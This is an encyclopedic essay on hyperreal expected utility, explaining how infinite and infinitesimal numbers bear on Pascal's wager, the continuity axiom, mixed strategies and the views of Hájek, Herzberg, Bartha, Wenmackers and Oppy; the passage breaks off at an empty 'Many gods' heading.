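# Hyperreal expected utility: decision theory with infinite payoffs and infinitesimal probabilities

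## Why does an infinite payoff break expected utility, and what are hyperreal numbers?

Hyperreal expected utility is a version of decision theory in which outcomes can have infinite values of different sizes. Standard decision theory uses only real numbers, the numbers on the number line, and has problems with infinite payoffs. Much of the philosophical work on these problems concerns Pascal's wager.

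In the standard theory, an agent who does not know how things will turn out gives each possible outcome a probability and a utility, a number for how much she values it. The expected utility of an act is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability, and the theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, describe a coin bet that pays $10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. For someone who values every dollar equally, taking the bet has an expected utility of (½ × 10) + (½ × −1) = 4.5. Declining has an expected utility of 0, so she should take the bet.

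### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, applied this kind of reasoning to belief in God. He thought that reason cannot settle whether God exists, that everyone has to bet one way or the other, and that the prize for betting on a God who exists is infinite. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, puts the choice in a two-by-two table, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ stand for any finite utilities:

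| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Wagering for God means taking up a way of life that fosters belief, since perhaps nobody can believe at will. Let p be the agent's probability that God exists, and let f₁ be the finite payoff of wagering for God if God does not exist. Wagering for God is then worth p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁, which is ∞, while wagering against is worth some finite amount. Wagering for God therefore has the higher expected utility for any real p above zero, even one in a billion.

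The symbol ∞ here comes from the extended real numbers, which are the reals plus one element above all of them and one below. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives two rules for ∞: ∞ + r = ∞ for any real r, and ∞ × r = ∞ for any positive real r. Hájek calls these properties reflexivity under addition and reflexivity under multiplication. The addition rule fits Pascal's remark that a unit joined to infinity adds nothing to it. The multiplication rule makes the probability p drop out of the calculation, and it also causes most of the problems for expected utility.

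### The continuity axiom and McClennen's objection

The usual justification for maximising expected utility, rather than, say, playing safe, is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It derives utilities from an agent's preferences among gambles, provided those preferences meet certain conditions. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (Bartha 2007) lists the conditions in a textbook form. The agent can rank any two gambles, and her rankings are transitive. Other things equal, she prefers a gamble with a better prize or a better chance of the better prize. She values a gamble whose prizes are further gambles by the overall chances of the final prizes. Finally, her preferences satisfy the continuity axiom: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C with real-number probabilities is exactly as good as B.

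Anyone whose preferences meet all these conditions has a real-valued utility function that ranks options as she does and gives every gamble a utility equal to its expected utility. Maximising expected utility then means choosing what she prefers. Without the conditions, a gamble might be worth more or less to her than its expected utility.

Hájek and Jackson explain the continuity axiom with an imaginary dial that sets the chance of getting salvation rather than $0. When the chance is 1, the gamble is better than a sure dollar, and when it is 0, the gamble is worse. Continuity requires a setting in between at which the gamble is exactly as good as the dollar. If salvation is worth ∞, there is no such setting, because the gamble is worth ∞ at every chance above zero and 0 at zero, but never 1, the value of the dollar.

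Edward McClennen concluded in 1994 that the wager needs both an infinite payoff and the rule of maximising expected utility, but the theorem behind the rule has axioms that exclude infinite payoffs. Bartha shows that infinite payoffs violate more than continuity. Suppose a gamble offers either salvation or a consolation prize. Raising the value of the consolation prize from 0 to 1 should make the gamble better, but its expected utility is ∞ in both cases. Raising the probability of salvation from one positive number to another also leaves the expected utility at ∞.

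None of this shows that a person with such preferences is irrational. Lehmann, in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, describes a patient who will die within weeks unless surgery gives her a long and happy life, but who may die during the operation. If she would choose surgery at any chance of success above zero, she violates continuity, yet Lehmann declines to call her irrational. That seems right, at least as a reason to treat the axiom as open to dispute. But as McClennen points out, someone who drops continuity needs a new reason to maximise expected utility, because the old theorem no longer applies.

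### Tossing a coin for salvation

Even if we set this problem aside and grant Pascal the table, the positive probability and the rule, his conclusion does not follow. Richard Jeffrey observed in 1983 that a 0.99 chance of heaven and a 0.01 chance of heaven have the same infinite expected value, although any agent would and should strongly prefer the 0.99 chance. Antony Duff argued in 1986 that every course of action leaves some chance that one will come to believe, so every course of action has infinite expected value.

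Hájek built these observations into a general argument that the wager is invalid. Someone could toss a fair coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. This is a mixed strategy, one that lets a chance event decide which act to perform. Its expected utility is half of ∞ plus half of something finite, which is ∞, so it is exactly as good as wagering outright. The same is true of wagering only if a die lands six, or only if a lottery ticket wins. Someone who ignores the question and goes for a beer still has some chance of ending up wagering for God, and so does a practising devil worshipper. Every act therefore has infinite expected utility, and expected utility theory gives no reason to choose one over another.

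Some philosophers would add that this chance can never be zero, because they accept regularity, the requirement that every possible event have a probability above zero. Hájek regards this appeal as overkill, since the coin example is enough to refute the claim that Pascal's premises require wagering outright.

George Schlesinger proposed breaking ties by choosing the act with the best chance of the prize. This is sensible, but Pascal's argument contains no such premise, and Bartha reports the complaint that it looks ad hoc until someone fits it into a systematic account of preference. Bradley Monton offered a different defence in 2011. If the coin lands tails, the agent is back where she started, so she has the same reason to toss again, and repeated tosses will lead her to wager with probability 1. Robertson replied in 2012 with a counterexample. If the agent rolls a four-sided die, then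 a nine-sided one, then a sixteen-sided one, and so on, wagering only on a 1, her chance of ever wagering is one half. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenny Easwaran and Monton then proved that uncountably many rolls would restore the certainty. But nobody can roll a die uncountably many times, and even if this defence worked, the expected utilities would still be tied at the moment of choice.

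Doubting the wager does not break the tie among all acts either. If a doubter gives Pascal's premises, taken together, even a tiny positive probability of being true, that probability times ∞ is still ∞. The Encyclopedia calls this result "Pascal's Revenge".

The problem may be the symbol ∞ rather than infinite value itself. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2020) considers three coin flips that all pay ∞ on heads. On tails, the first pays 10,000, the second pays nothing and the third loses 10,000. The first is clearly the best and the third the worst, but expected utility cannot rank them because all three are worth ∞. If tails instead brings an infinite loss, the expected utility becomes ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, even for a coin biased nine to one in the agent's favour. Decision theory needs infinite numbers that behave like ordinary ones, and Georg Cantor's do not. Adding a finite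 number to one of his infinite cardinals, which measure the sizes of sets, leaves it unchanged, just as with ∞. With his ordinals, which measure positions in a sequence, the result of an addition can depend on the order of the terms.

### Building the hyperreals

The hyperreal numbers extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitesimal numbers and keep the ordinary rules of arithmetic. An infinitesimal is a number greater than zero and smaller than every positive real number. Gottfried Leibniz used such quantities in his calculus, and the logician Abraham Robinson gave them a rigorous foundation in the 1960s. Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) describes the construction for readers outside mathematics, and Wenmackers's *Hyperreals and Their Applications* (2012) gives the formal version.

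Mathematicians can construct the real numbers from sequences of fractions. For example, the sequence 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, ... approaches the square root of 2, so it can stand for that number. The hyperreals are built in a similar way from sequences of real numbers, except that these sequences don't have to approach any number. The sequence 5, 5, 5, ... represents the real number 5, and 1, 2, 3, ... represents an infinite number. Sequences are added and multiplied position by position.

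If every sequence counted as a separate number, division would break down. For example, the product of 0, 1, 1, 1, ... and 1, 0, 0, 0, ... is 0 at every position, although neither factor is 0 throughout. The solution is to treat two sequences as the same number when they agree on a "large" set of positions. If a set counts as large when it misses only finitely many positions, the first sequence represents 1 and the second represents 0, so their product should be 0.

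That is not quite enough. The sequences 0, 1, 0, 1, ... and 1, 0, 1, 0, ... also multiply to zero, and each differs from zero at infinitely many positions. Something has to decide whether the odd positions or the even positions count as large. A free ultrafilter makes this decision for every set of positions at once, under four rules:

- A set that misses only finitely many positions is large.
- Of any set and its complement, exactly one is large.
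- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- The overlap of two large sets is large.

If the set of odd positions is large, then 0, 1, 0, 1, ... equals 0 and 1, 0, 1, 0, ... equals 1. If the set of even positions is large, these values are swapped. Proving that a free ultrafilter exists requires the axiom of choice, and nobody can write one out in full. Some hyperreal values depend on which free ultrafilter a theorist picks, but a comparison that holds at every position from some point onwards holds under all of them.

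One hyperreal is smaller than another when its entries are smaller on a large set of positions. Let ω be the number represented by the sequence 1, 2, 3, .... It is greater than a million because its entries exceed a million at every position after the millionth, and by the same reasoning it is greater than every real number. Its reciprocal, 1/ω, is represented by 1, ½, ⅓, ..., which is positive everywhere but eventually falls below any positive real, so 1/ω is infinitesimal. Half of ω is represented by ½, 1, 1½, ..., which is smaller than ω at every position. ω + 1 is represented by 2, 3, 4, ..., which is larger than ω at every position, so salvation worth ω can now be surpassed. Hájek uses this drawback to build a dilemma for any repair of the wager.

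By the transfer principle, any first-order statement that is true of the real numbers is also true of the hyperreals, so such facts don't need to be checked one at a time. A statement is first-order if words like "every" and "some" range over numbers, not sets of numbers. For example, half of any positive real number is smaller than the number itself. The same is therefore true of every positive hyperreal, including infinite ones, so ½ × ω cannot equal ω.

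Statements that are not first-order can hold for the reals but fail for the hyperreals. For example, every nonempty set of reals with an upper bound has a least upper bound, but this is a statement about sets, and Wenmackers gives the set of infinitesimals as a counterexample among the hyperreals. The number 1 is an upper bound for this set, but there is no least upper bound. No infinitesimal can be an upper bound, because doubling a positive infinitesimal gives a larger one. Any upper bound must therefore be larger than every infinitesimal, and half of it is a smaller upper bound.

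The mathematician John Conway introduced the surreal numbers in the 1970s. Like the hyperreals, they include infinite and infinitesimal numbers that obey ordinary arithmetic, but he built them without sequences or ultrafilters. Each surreal number is defined by a left set and a right set of numbers already constructed, and it is greater than everything in the left set and less than everything in the right set. The construction starts with two empty sets, which define 0, and ω is the first number to appear that is greater than 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on.

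### The wager with ω in the table

Let the probability that God exists be 1/1000 and let salvation be worth ω. Suppose that wagering is worth 10 if God does not exist, and that not wagering is worth 20 whether God exists or not, so living religiously leaves a person worse off by 10 if God does not exist. Wagering is then worth ω/1000 + (999/1000 × 10), or ω/1000 + 9.99. A fair coin toss between the two acts is worth half of that plus half of 20, or ω/2000 + 14.995.

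| Act | Value with ∞ | Value with ω |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | ω/1000 + 9.99 |
| Toss a fair coin | ∞ | ω/2000 + 14.995 |
| Do not wager | 20 | 20 |

When salvation is worth ω, wagering ranks strictly first, the coin second and not wagering last. In the sequence for each act, the nth term is the act's expected utility if salvation is worth n. The ranking is reversed up to position 10,009, all three acts are worth exactly 20 at position 10,010, and the ranking holds from position 10,011 onwards. The positions before 10,011 form a finite set, which no free ultrafilter counts as large, so they don't affect the ranking.

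The choice of 10 and 20 does not matter. Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, derives a formula for the gap between wagering outright and a mixed strategy that wagers with chance q. In the notation of Pascal's table, with ω for salvation, it is

p(1 − q)(ω − f₂) + (1 − p)(1 − q)(f₁ − f₃).

When p is a positive real number and q is a real number below 1, the first term is infinite and the second is finite, so the gap is infinite whatever the finite utilities are. In the example, the gap is ω/2000 − 5.005.

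If the beer drinker has a one-in-a-million chance of ending up wagering for God, her evening out is still worth an infinite amount, ω/1,000,000,000 plus a little under 20. Hájek notes this odd consequence but thinks a defender of the wager could accept it, because options with a greater chance of wagering for God now have greater value, as they should.

Introducing ω does not restore the continuity axiom, however. A gamble that pays ω with probability p and otherwise nothing is worth pω, so it is exactly as good as a sure 1 only if p = 1/ω, which is not a real number. *Evaluating the Infinite* points out that one must therefore either give up the axiom or restate it to allow infinitesimal probabilities. Meeting McClennen's demand for a justification then requires a new theorem in place of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Herzberg proved one for hyperreal utilities. In *Formal Power Series Representations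 in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, Pedersen and Alexander (2025) proved, without a continuity axiom, that complete preferences meeting a coherence condition always have a utility representation in some ordered number system extending the reals.

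## Does an infinite hyperreal payoff rescue Pascal's wager?

With ω in the table, Pascal's conclusion follows from his premises, but the argument may no longer be the one he had in mind. Hájek set two requirements for any repaired version, which Bartha states roughly as follows:

- **Overriding utility.** The utility of salvation must outweigh every other utility in the calculation, so that the exact probability of God's existence makes no difference as long as it is above zero.
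- **Distinguishable expectations.** The smaller the chance that a strategy leads to wagering for God, the smaller its expected utility must be.

If the payoff is ∞, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God has the same expectation as wagering outright. An infinite hyperreal payoff ω keeps the expectations infinite and distinguishes the two strategies if p, the probability that God exists, is a positive real number. A strategy that wagers for God with real probability q has expectation pqω plus a finite amount, which exceeds every finite value whenever q is above zero. This is greater than the expectation of a strategy with a smaller real probability r by p(q − r)ω plus a finite amount, which is positive and infinite. The calculation uses only ordinary arithmetic, so an infinite surreal payoff works equally well. If p is infinitesimal, however, pω can be finite, and neither result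 is guaranteed.

Hájek also considered utilities that are pairs of numbers, one for earthly goods and one for heavenly goods, with any heavenly gain outranking every earthly one. If salvation has heavenly value 1 and everything else has 0, wagering outright has an expected heavenly value of p, and a mixed strategy has pq. This version also meets both requirements.

### Hájek's dilemma

A hyperreal payoff can't capture Pascal's view that nothing could be better than salvation. If salvation is worth ω, then a payoff of ω + 1 is better, and ω² exceeds ω by the same factor that ω exceeds 1. Pairs of numbers don't capture his view either, because one can always add a third kind of good that outranks the heavenly kind.

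Hájek therefore poses a dilemma. If the utility of salvation is reflexive under both addition and multiplication, as ∞ is, Pascal's argument is invalid. If it is reflexive under neither, salvation is far from the best thing possible. Pascal needs a utility that stays the same when a finite amount is added but shrinks when multiplied by a probability below 1, and Hájek saw no prospect of finding one. No number system with ordinary subtraction contains such a utility, because if I + 1 = I, subtracting I from both sides gives 1 = 0.

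One reply, which Wenmackers made in 2018, is that larger numbers on the utility scale are harmless because they need not correspond to any possible reward. Similarly, if the best prize in a raffle is worth 10, nobody infers that there must be a prize worth 11. Bartha rejects this reply as unfaithful to Pascal, for whom the value of salvation was absolutely infinite. He also asks why human utility should stop at ω when ω + 1 is plainly available. The raffle seems a fair answer to that question, since the number ω + 1 is available but a reward of that size may not be. His objection that the reply is unfaithful to Pascal is harder to answer.

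Other writers give up some of Pascal's theology. Hájek and Jackson report Michael Rota's suggestion that salvation may be the best thing human beings are capable of, given their present nature, even though we can imagine greater goods. They also cite Jackson and Rogers, who hold that a high chance of an infinite good is better than a low one. Jackson and Rogers find this much more plausible than the claim that salvation is the best thing possible, so if only one of the two claims can be kept, the one about salvation should be dropped.

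Herzberg doubts that Pascal was committed to the claim. Right after remarking that a unit adds nothing to infinity, Pascal writes that the finite is annihilated in the presence of the infinite. Herzberg takes this to mean that the ratio of a finite good to an infinite one is infinitesimal, which is true in the hyperreals. He adds that a saved person would be better off still if her loved ones were saved too, and that the Gospel of Matthew speaks of the least and the great in the kingdom of heaven. He concedes that Pascal wrote next to nothing about ranks in heaven. If Herzberg's reading is possible, a hyperreal wager conflicts with one interpretation of Pascal but with nothing he plainly said.

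### A new reason to maximise expected utility

Separately from this dilemma, McClennen objects that the classical theorem cannot justify maximising expected utility once payoffs are infinite. Herzberg answers with a hyperreal version of that theorem. It applies to an agent who ranks gambles with hyperreal probabilities and whose ranking is "internal", a technical condition explained below. A hyperreal utility function that assigns every gamble its expected utility can represent her ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies four axioms. Two carry over from the classical theorem: she can rank any two gambles, and her rankings are transitive. The third, **independence**, requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, at the same hyperreal probability above zero, never changes which of the two is better. The fourth, **infinitesimal continuity**, requires that if y ranks strictly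 between x and z, then some mixture of x and z is worse than y and another is better, where the mixing probabilities are hyperreals strictly between 0 and 1.

Herzberg compares the last axiom, infinitesimal continuity, with a standard form of continuity that is the same except that it allows only real probabilities. Suppose that getting nothing is worth 0, a dollar is worth 1 and salvation is worth ω. Every positive real chance of salvation is better than the dollar, so standard continuity fails. But a chance of 1/(2ω) is worth only ½, which is less than the dollar, so infinitesimal continuity holds. Someone who would give up a dollar for any chance of salvation, even an infinitesimal one, still violates infinitesimal continuity.

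The other axioms are now more demanding, because the agent must have consistent preferences about infinitesimal chances. Herzberg stresses that the agent only has to be able to compare gambles involving such probabilities, and need not assign an infinitesimal probability to God's existence.

The proof applies the transfer principle to the classical theorem. That theorem is about preference relations and utility functions as well as numbers, and the principle covers such relations and functions only if they are internal. In the sequence construction, an internal ranking comes from a sequence of ordinary rankings, one for each position, and one gamble is better than another if it is better at a large set of positions. In the dollar example, the nth ranking belongs to an ordinary agent for whom salvation is worth n. Each agent has a real-valued utility function, and together these functions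 form the hyperreal one.

The theorem needs this condition. Suppose an agent prefers a dollar to every infinitesimal chance of salvation, but prefers every larger chance of salvation to the dollar. This seems a natural attitude for a follower of Pascal, and such a ranking can satisfy all four axioms. On a scale where nothing is worth 0 and salvation is worth 1, the dollar would have to be worth more than every infinitesimal and less than every other positive hyperreal. No such hyperreal exists, because the set of infinitesimals has no least upper bound. Her ranking is not internal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

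Herzberg regards the restriction as minor, because the models mathematicians use in applications are internal anyway. For problems with finitely many outcomes, such as the wager, he also offers a replacement condition that is easier to grasp. It is enough that the ranking is defined by a formula, which may use ordinary functions extended to the hyperreals, = and <, and particular hyperreal numbers. Such a formula cannot express the property of being infinitesimal, so the agent in the last paragraph remains excluded.

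Expected utility therefore still has support without ordinary continuity. An agent who meets Herzberg's conditions gets what she prefers by maximising hyperreal expected utility, just as an ordinary agent does with real utilities.

### Herzberg's second number set

The hyperreal theorem doesn't resolve Hájek's dilemma, since ω + 1 is still greater than ω. For that purpose Herzberg constructs another set of utilities. It contains all the real numbers and, for every real q above 0 and up to 1, an infinite element qI. The greatest element is I itself, the utility of salvation. The set has these rules:

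- Every qI is greater than every real number, and qI is less than rI when q is less than r.
- A gamble that gives qI with chance r above zero, and otherwise a real number x, is worth (rq)I, whatever x is.
- A gamble that gives qI with chance r, and otherwise sI, is worth (rq + (1 − r)s)I.

Here I + x = I for every real x, but ½I is less than I. This is the combination that Hájek thought impossible. In the wager, a mixed strategy with chance q is worth

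p(qI + (1 − q)f₂) + (1 − p)(qf₁ + (1 − q)f₃) = qpI,

while wagering outright is worth pI, which is more whenever q is below 1. (Herzberg's text misprints the value of the mixed strategy as (1 − q)pI, but a later proof in the same paper has it right.)

The drawback is that finite goods no longer matter once there is any chance of salvation. A gamble with equal chances of salvation and 0 is worth ½I, and so is a gamble with equal chances of salvation and 1. This violates independence, which requires the second gamble to be better because 1 is better than 0. Bartha found the same problem with ∞.

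Changing the details of the set will not help, because the fault comes from Hájek's demand that I + x = I for every real x. Multiplying both sides by q gives qI + qx = qI. Since qx can be any real number, every chance of salvation absorbs finite goods just as salvation does. The only way to avoid this is to give up the usual rules for mixing. In an appendix, Herzberg tries a set in which only I absorbs finite goods, and those rules fail. A coin toss between a 0.5 chance and a 0.6 chance of salvation gets a heavenly score of 0.3, which is worse than either.

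Independence holds in the second set only if the agent is indifferent among all the finite outcomes, and Herzberg's representation theorem for this set assumes this indifference. He defends the assumption on theological grounds. God may leave unbelievers alone, which would make f₂ equal to f₃, and the earthly benefits of a religious life may offset its sacrifices, which would make f₁ equal to f₃.

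But if living religiously involves no loss, an infinite payoff is hardly necessary. Wagering for God is then never worse than not wagering, and better if God exists, so any positive probability that God exists and any reward above f₃ are enough. The theorem even assumes ordinary continuity, and its proof relabels the values of a real-valued utility function. It doesn't cover the person Pascal most needs to persuade, who expects to lose something by living religiously.

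### Bartha's relative utilities

Bartha thinks Hájek's reasoning is correct for theories that give each outcome a single utility. He replaces single utilities with ratios. For ordinary finite goods, the utility of A relative to B is

U(A, B; Z) = (u(A) − u(Z)) / (u(B) − u(Z)),

where u is the agent's utility function and the base point Z is an outcome no better than A or B. If Z, B and A are worth 0, 10 and 20, the ratio is 2. Changing the unit or the zero of the scale makes no difference to it.

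To allow for infinite value, Bartha defines the ratio directly from preferences. Suppose A is better than B, and consider gambles that give A with some real-valued chance and otherwise Z. There is a threshold α such that gambles with a lower chance of A are no better than B and gambles with a higher chance are no worse than B. The relative utility U(A, B; Z) is 1/α. If α is 0, the relative utility is infinite, which means that every gamble with a chance of A above zero is at least as good as B. The threshold always exists, because every bounded, nonempty set of real numbers has a least upper bound. Bartha therefore does not need the continuity axiom, and he keeps all the others.

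From these axioms he proves that the relative utility of a gamble is its expected relative utility. The agent should then maximise expected utility relative to the best outcome. In the wager that outcome is salvation, which scores 1 relative to itself, while every finite outcome scores 0. Wagering outright is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, and a mixed strategy with chance q is worth pq. Not wagering is worth 0. With p = 1/1000 and the finite payoffs used earlier (10 for a religious life without God, 20 for not wagering), the three approaches give these values:

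| Act | Hyperreal ω | Herzberg's second set | Bartha, relative to salvation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ω/1000 + 9.99 | I/1000 | 1/1000 |
| Toss a fair coin | ω/2000 + 14.995 | I/2000 | 1/2000 |
| Do not wager | 20 | 20 | 0 |

All three rank the acts in the same order. Bartha's scores are the fractions that multiply I in Herzberg's second set, and both leave out the finite terms that the hyperreals include.

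Bartha's scores relative to salvation give all worldly goods 0. Jordan Howard Sobel criticized a similar proposal by Richard Swinburne on the grounds that such a scale misrepresents Pascal, who did distinguish among worldly goods. Bartha recovers the differences by scoring outcomes relative to not wagering when there is no God. A religious life without God then scores 10/20, or 0.5, and salvation scores ∞. These scores rank the finite outcomes but no longer separate wagering outright from tossing a coin, so choosing an act still requires the scores relative to salvation.

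Acts can still tie, and Bartha proposes to break such ties by striking out any tied act that another one dominates, moving the base point up to the worst remaining outcome, and calculating again. This settles his own example, but not every case. Suppose two religious orders offer the same 1/1000 chance of salvation. If there is no God, life in the first is worth 10, and life in the second is worth 30 or 0 with equal chances. Neither order dominates the other, and both score 1/1000 relative to salvation however often the agent repeats the procedure. Relative to any finite good better than the base point, both score ∞. If salvation is instead worth the hyperreal ω, the second order is better by 999/1000 × 5 = 4.995.

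Bartha's axioms still favour the second order, because they require the agent to prefer a gamble with a better consolation prize, but his scores don't reflect this preference. His agent can prefer salvation plus a dollar to salvation alone, although the relative utility of the two is 1. This is the main difference from Herzberg's second set, where an agent is indifferent between options of equal utility. Because finite additions still affect the preferences of Bartha's agent, independence holds without the assumption that all finite goods are equal, which makes his approach the better of the two ways out of the dilemma.

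It is less clear whether he has shown that salvation is unsurpassable. He considers the objection that another outcome might be infinitely better, and replies that his theory doesn't fix the number of levels of value, so one can consistently suppose that salvation is at the top. But one can equally suppose that no outcome is worth more than ω, which is the reply he rejected. The advantage of relative utilities is that they leave no unused numbers above salvation to raise the question of whether another outcome could be better.

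On Bartha's definition, giving salvation infinite utility relative to earthly goods means that the agent already prefers any positive real probability of salvation to any of those goods. He accepts that the wager won't persuade a sceptic who lacks these preferences. Herzberg's theorem has the same limitation because it also derives utilities from preferences. An agent who would not trade a comfortable life for a one-in-a-billion chance of heaven doesn't value heaven at ω, and neither theory gives her a reason to change her mind.

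Someone who wants to keep continuity can use a finite payoff instead. Hájek and Jackson point out that Pascal's audience is finite, so there is a smallest positive probability that anyone in it gives to God, and a large enough finite reward makes wagering best for everyone who gives God a positive probability. If the smallest such probability is one in a million and the other payoffs are again 10 and 20, any reward above 10,000,010 is enough, and tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is worse than wagering outright. The classical theorem then applies unchanged. However, salvation is again not the best thing conceivable, and the sceptic still has to value it that highly.

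## Can infinitesimal probabilities cancel huge payoffs, in the wager and in Pascal's mugging?

If salvation is worth ω, wagering for God is best at any positive real probability that God exists. But the hyperreals also contain the reciprocal of ω, 1/ω, and a sceptic can assign that probability to God's existence. She has not ruled God out, because 1/ω is above zero, but multiplying it by ω gives only 1. Whether this is a good way to resist the wager depends partly on the arithmetic and partly on whether anyone has a reason to assign such a probability.

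### Reasons for an infinitesimal credence

One reason is regularity, the requirement that every possible event have a probability above zero, which real numbers cannot always meet. Hájek and Jackson give the example of a radium atom, which may decay at any instant. The standard theory gives it probability 0 of decaying at exactly noon, although it might do so. Giving every instant a small positive real probability is impossible. Fewer than ten instants can each have a probability above one tenth, fewer than a hundred can each have one above one hundredth, and so on, so all the instants with positive real probability can be put in a single list. There are uncountably many instants, so no list contains them all, and some must have probability 0.

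A fair lottery with infinitely many tickets, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, raises a similar problem. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2011), in *Non-Archimedean Probability*, prove that if the tickets have equal probabilities above zero, those probabilities must be infinitesimal. If they were positive real numbers, the total for some finite number of tickets would exceed 1. Bruno de Finetti preferred to give every ticket probability 0 and drop the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up.

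*Infinitesimal Probabilities* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, 2018) also describes problems with giving each ticket in a fair infinite lottery probability zero. If one of tickets 1, 2 and 3 has won, the chance that it was ticket 1 should be a third, but the usual formula for conditional probability divides by zero. A ticket would be worth no more than no ticket, however large the prize. The usual rule for learning from evidence never raises a probability of zero, so someone who drew the winning ticket could never use it to come to believe they had won.

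Chen and Rubio describe how a person's choices would show that she has an infinitesimal credence. Rene gladly accepts a free ticket that pays $10 if it wins the infinite lottery, but she would not pay any sum for it, however small. The ticket is worth more than nothing to her but less than every positive real amount, so her credence that it will win is infinitesimal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* connects this to God by arguing that if there are infinitely many possible gods and reason favours none of them, treating them evenly means giving each an infinitesimal probability. Richard Gale offered an example in 1991. One possible god rewards all and only those who believe in him and step on exactly one sidewalk crack in their lives, another requires two cracks, another three, and so on.

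Oppy (2018) rejects Gale's argument in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*. He doubts that a fair lottery over such a list is possible, and points out that one can give the n-crack god a probability of 1/2ⁿ, which is real and positive for every n. He thinks there is a better case for infinitesimals if the possible gods are uncountable, like the instants at which the atom might decay. That seems right, but it shows only that most of these gods can't have a positive real probability, not that Pascal's God is one of them. A sceptic who thinks there is more evidence for Pascal's God than for the three-crack god has no reason to treat the two alike.

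### A probability theory with infinitesimals

Benci and colleagues designed their theory, non-Archimedean probability, with four aims. Every possible event should have a positive probability, and every set of outcomes should have a defined probability, which the standard theory cannot guarantee. The probabilities of separate events should add up even when there are infinitely many of them. Finally, the theory should allow a fair lottery over any set of outcomes, however large.

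The first axioms are close to the standard ones. The impossible event has probability 0, every other event has a probability greater than 0, and the set of all outcomes has probability 1. If two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Probabilities are drawn from a number system that contains the reals and may be larger. The last axiom replaces the standard rule for limits with one that builds an event's probability from its probabilities within finite samples.

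In the infinite lottery, the samples can be the first ticket, the first two tickets, the first three, and so on. Ticket 7's chance of winning is 0 in each of the first six samples, then 1/7, 1/8, 1/9 and so on. This sequence agrees with 1, ½, ⅓, ... from the seventh position onwards, so both represent 1/ω. Every other ticket gets 1/ω in the same way. (Benci and colleagues write 1/α, to avoid confusion with Cantor's ordinal ω, which has no reciprocal.) Tickets 1, 2 and 3 together get 3/ω, so the chance that ticket 1 won, given that one of the three did, is a third, as it should be.

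Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimal probabilities fail even in a simple case. Someone tosses a fair coin infinitely many times. The chance that all the tosses land heads is half the chance that all the tosses from the second onwards do. But the tosses from the second onwards are also an endless series of fair tosses, so the two chances should be equal, and the only number equal to half of itself is 0. Benci and colleagues reply that the chances are equal only if we calculate them in two different models that start counting at different tosses. Within either model, the second chance is twice the first.

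This reply removes the contradiction, but it makes the chance of an endless run of heads depend on the model as well as on the coin. A related worry is that infinitesimal probabilities are underdetermined. The *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025) reports Alexander Pruss's claim that one can always replace them with others that lead to the same decisions.

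### The wager at different infinitesimals

Pascal seems to have seen the difficulty. He limited his argument to cases with only finitely many chances of losing against the chance of winning. Wenmackers, in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, reads this condition as excluding infinitesimals. Yet Pascal also wrote that someone with a single chance out of an infinity would be right to play for an infinity of infinitely happy life, a claim the Stanford Encyclopedia calls far from obvious.

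Wenmackers (2018), in *Do Infinitesimal Probabilities Neutralize the Infinite Utility in Pascal's Wager?*, argues that any decision theory for cases like the wager should meet a "harmony" condition, under which every infinite number has an infinitesimal reciprocal and every nonzero infinitesimal has an infinite one. The extended reals fail this condition because ∞ has no such reciprocal, but the hyperreals meet it. A defender of the wager who uses ω as a utility therefore cannot object on mathematical grounds to 1/ω as a probability.

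Suppose again that wagering is worth 10 if God does not exist, and that not wagering is worth 20 in either case. If the probability that God exists is p, the expected utility of wagering is pω + (1 − p) × 10. The table leaves out infinitesimal amounts.

| Probability that God exists | Value of wagering | Value of not wagering | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | ω/1000 + 9.99 | 20 | Wager |
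| 1/√ω | √ω + 10 | 20 | Wager |
| 11/ω | 21 | 20 | Wager |
| 1/ω | 11 | 20 | Do not wager |
| 1/ω² | 10 | 20 | Do not wager |

An infinitesimal credence is therefore not enough to escape the wager. The number 1/√ω is smaller than every positive real, but multiplying it by ω gives √ω, which is infinite. The exact threshold is 10/(ω − 10), a little above 10/ω. Raising the reward also changes the answer. At a probability of 1/ω, salvation worth ω² makes wagering worth ω + 10.

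Wenmackers compares this to versions of the wager with a finite reward, whose success also depends on the exact combination of utility and probability. No finite reward is large enough for every positive real probability, and no hyperreal reward is large enough for every infinitesimal one, because a reward of u adds only 1 to the expected utility when its probability is 1/u. Allowing infinitesimal probabilities therefore makes it impossible to meet Hájek's requirement that salvation outweigh everything else at any probability above zero.

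Oppy thinks that allowing infinitesimal credences defeats the wager. If a utility can be so large that adding to it makes no difference, he sees no reason why a credence can't be so small that subtracting from it makes no difference. In his own system, which adds ∞ and a matching infinitesimal to the ordinary numbers, their product is undefined, because dividing an infinite set into infinitely many equal parts could leave one member in each part, or two, or infinitely many. The expected utility of wagering is therefore undefined and can't be used to decide whether to wager. He makes the same objection to Bartha's theory of relative utilities, which assumes that all probabilities are real numbers.

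The hyperreals avoid undefined products by distinguishing 1/ω from 2/ω and 11/ω. Oppy replies that the verdict then depends on the precise values, and that nothing favours one choice of values over another. The second claim is a little too strong, because a person's preferences can fix the product pω, where p is the probability of salvation and ω is its payoff. If a chance p of salvation is worth exactly as much to someone as one unit of earthly good, then pω is 1 for that person. But the wager again cannot persuade anyone who lacks the right preferences.

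### Many gods

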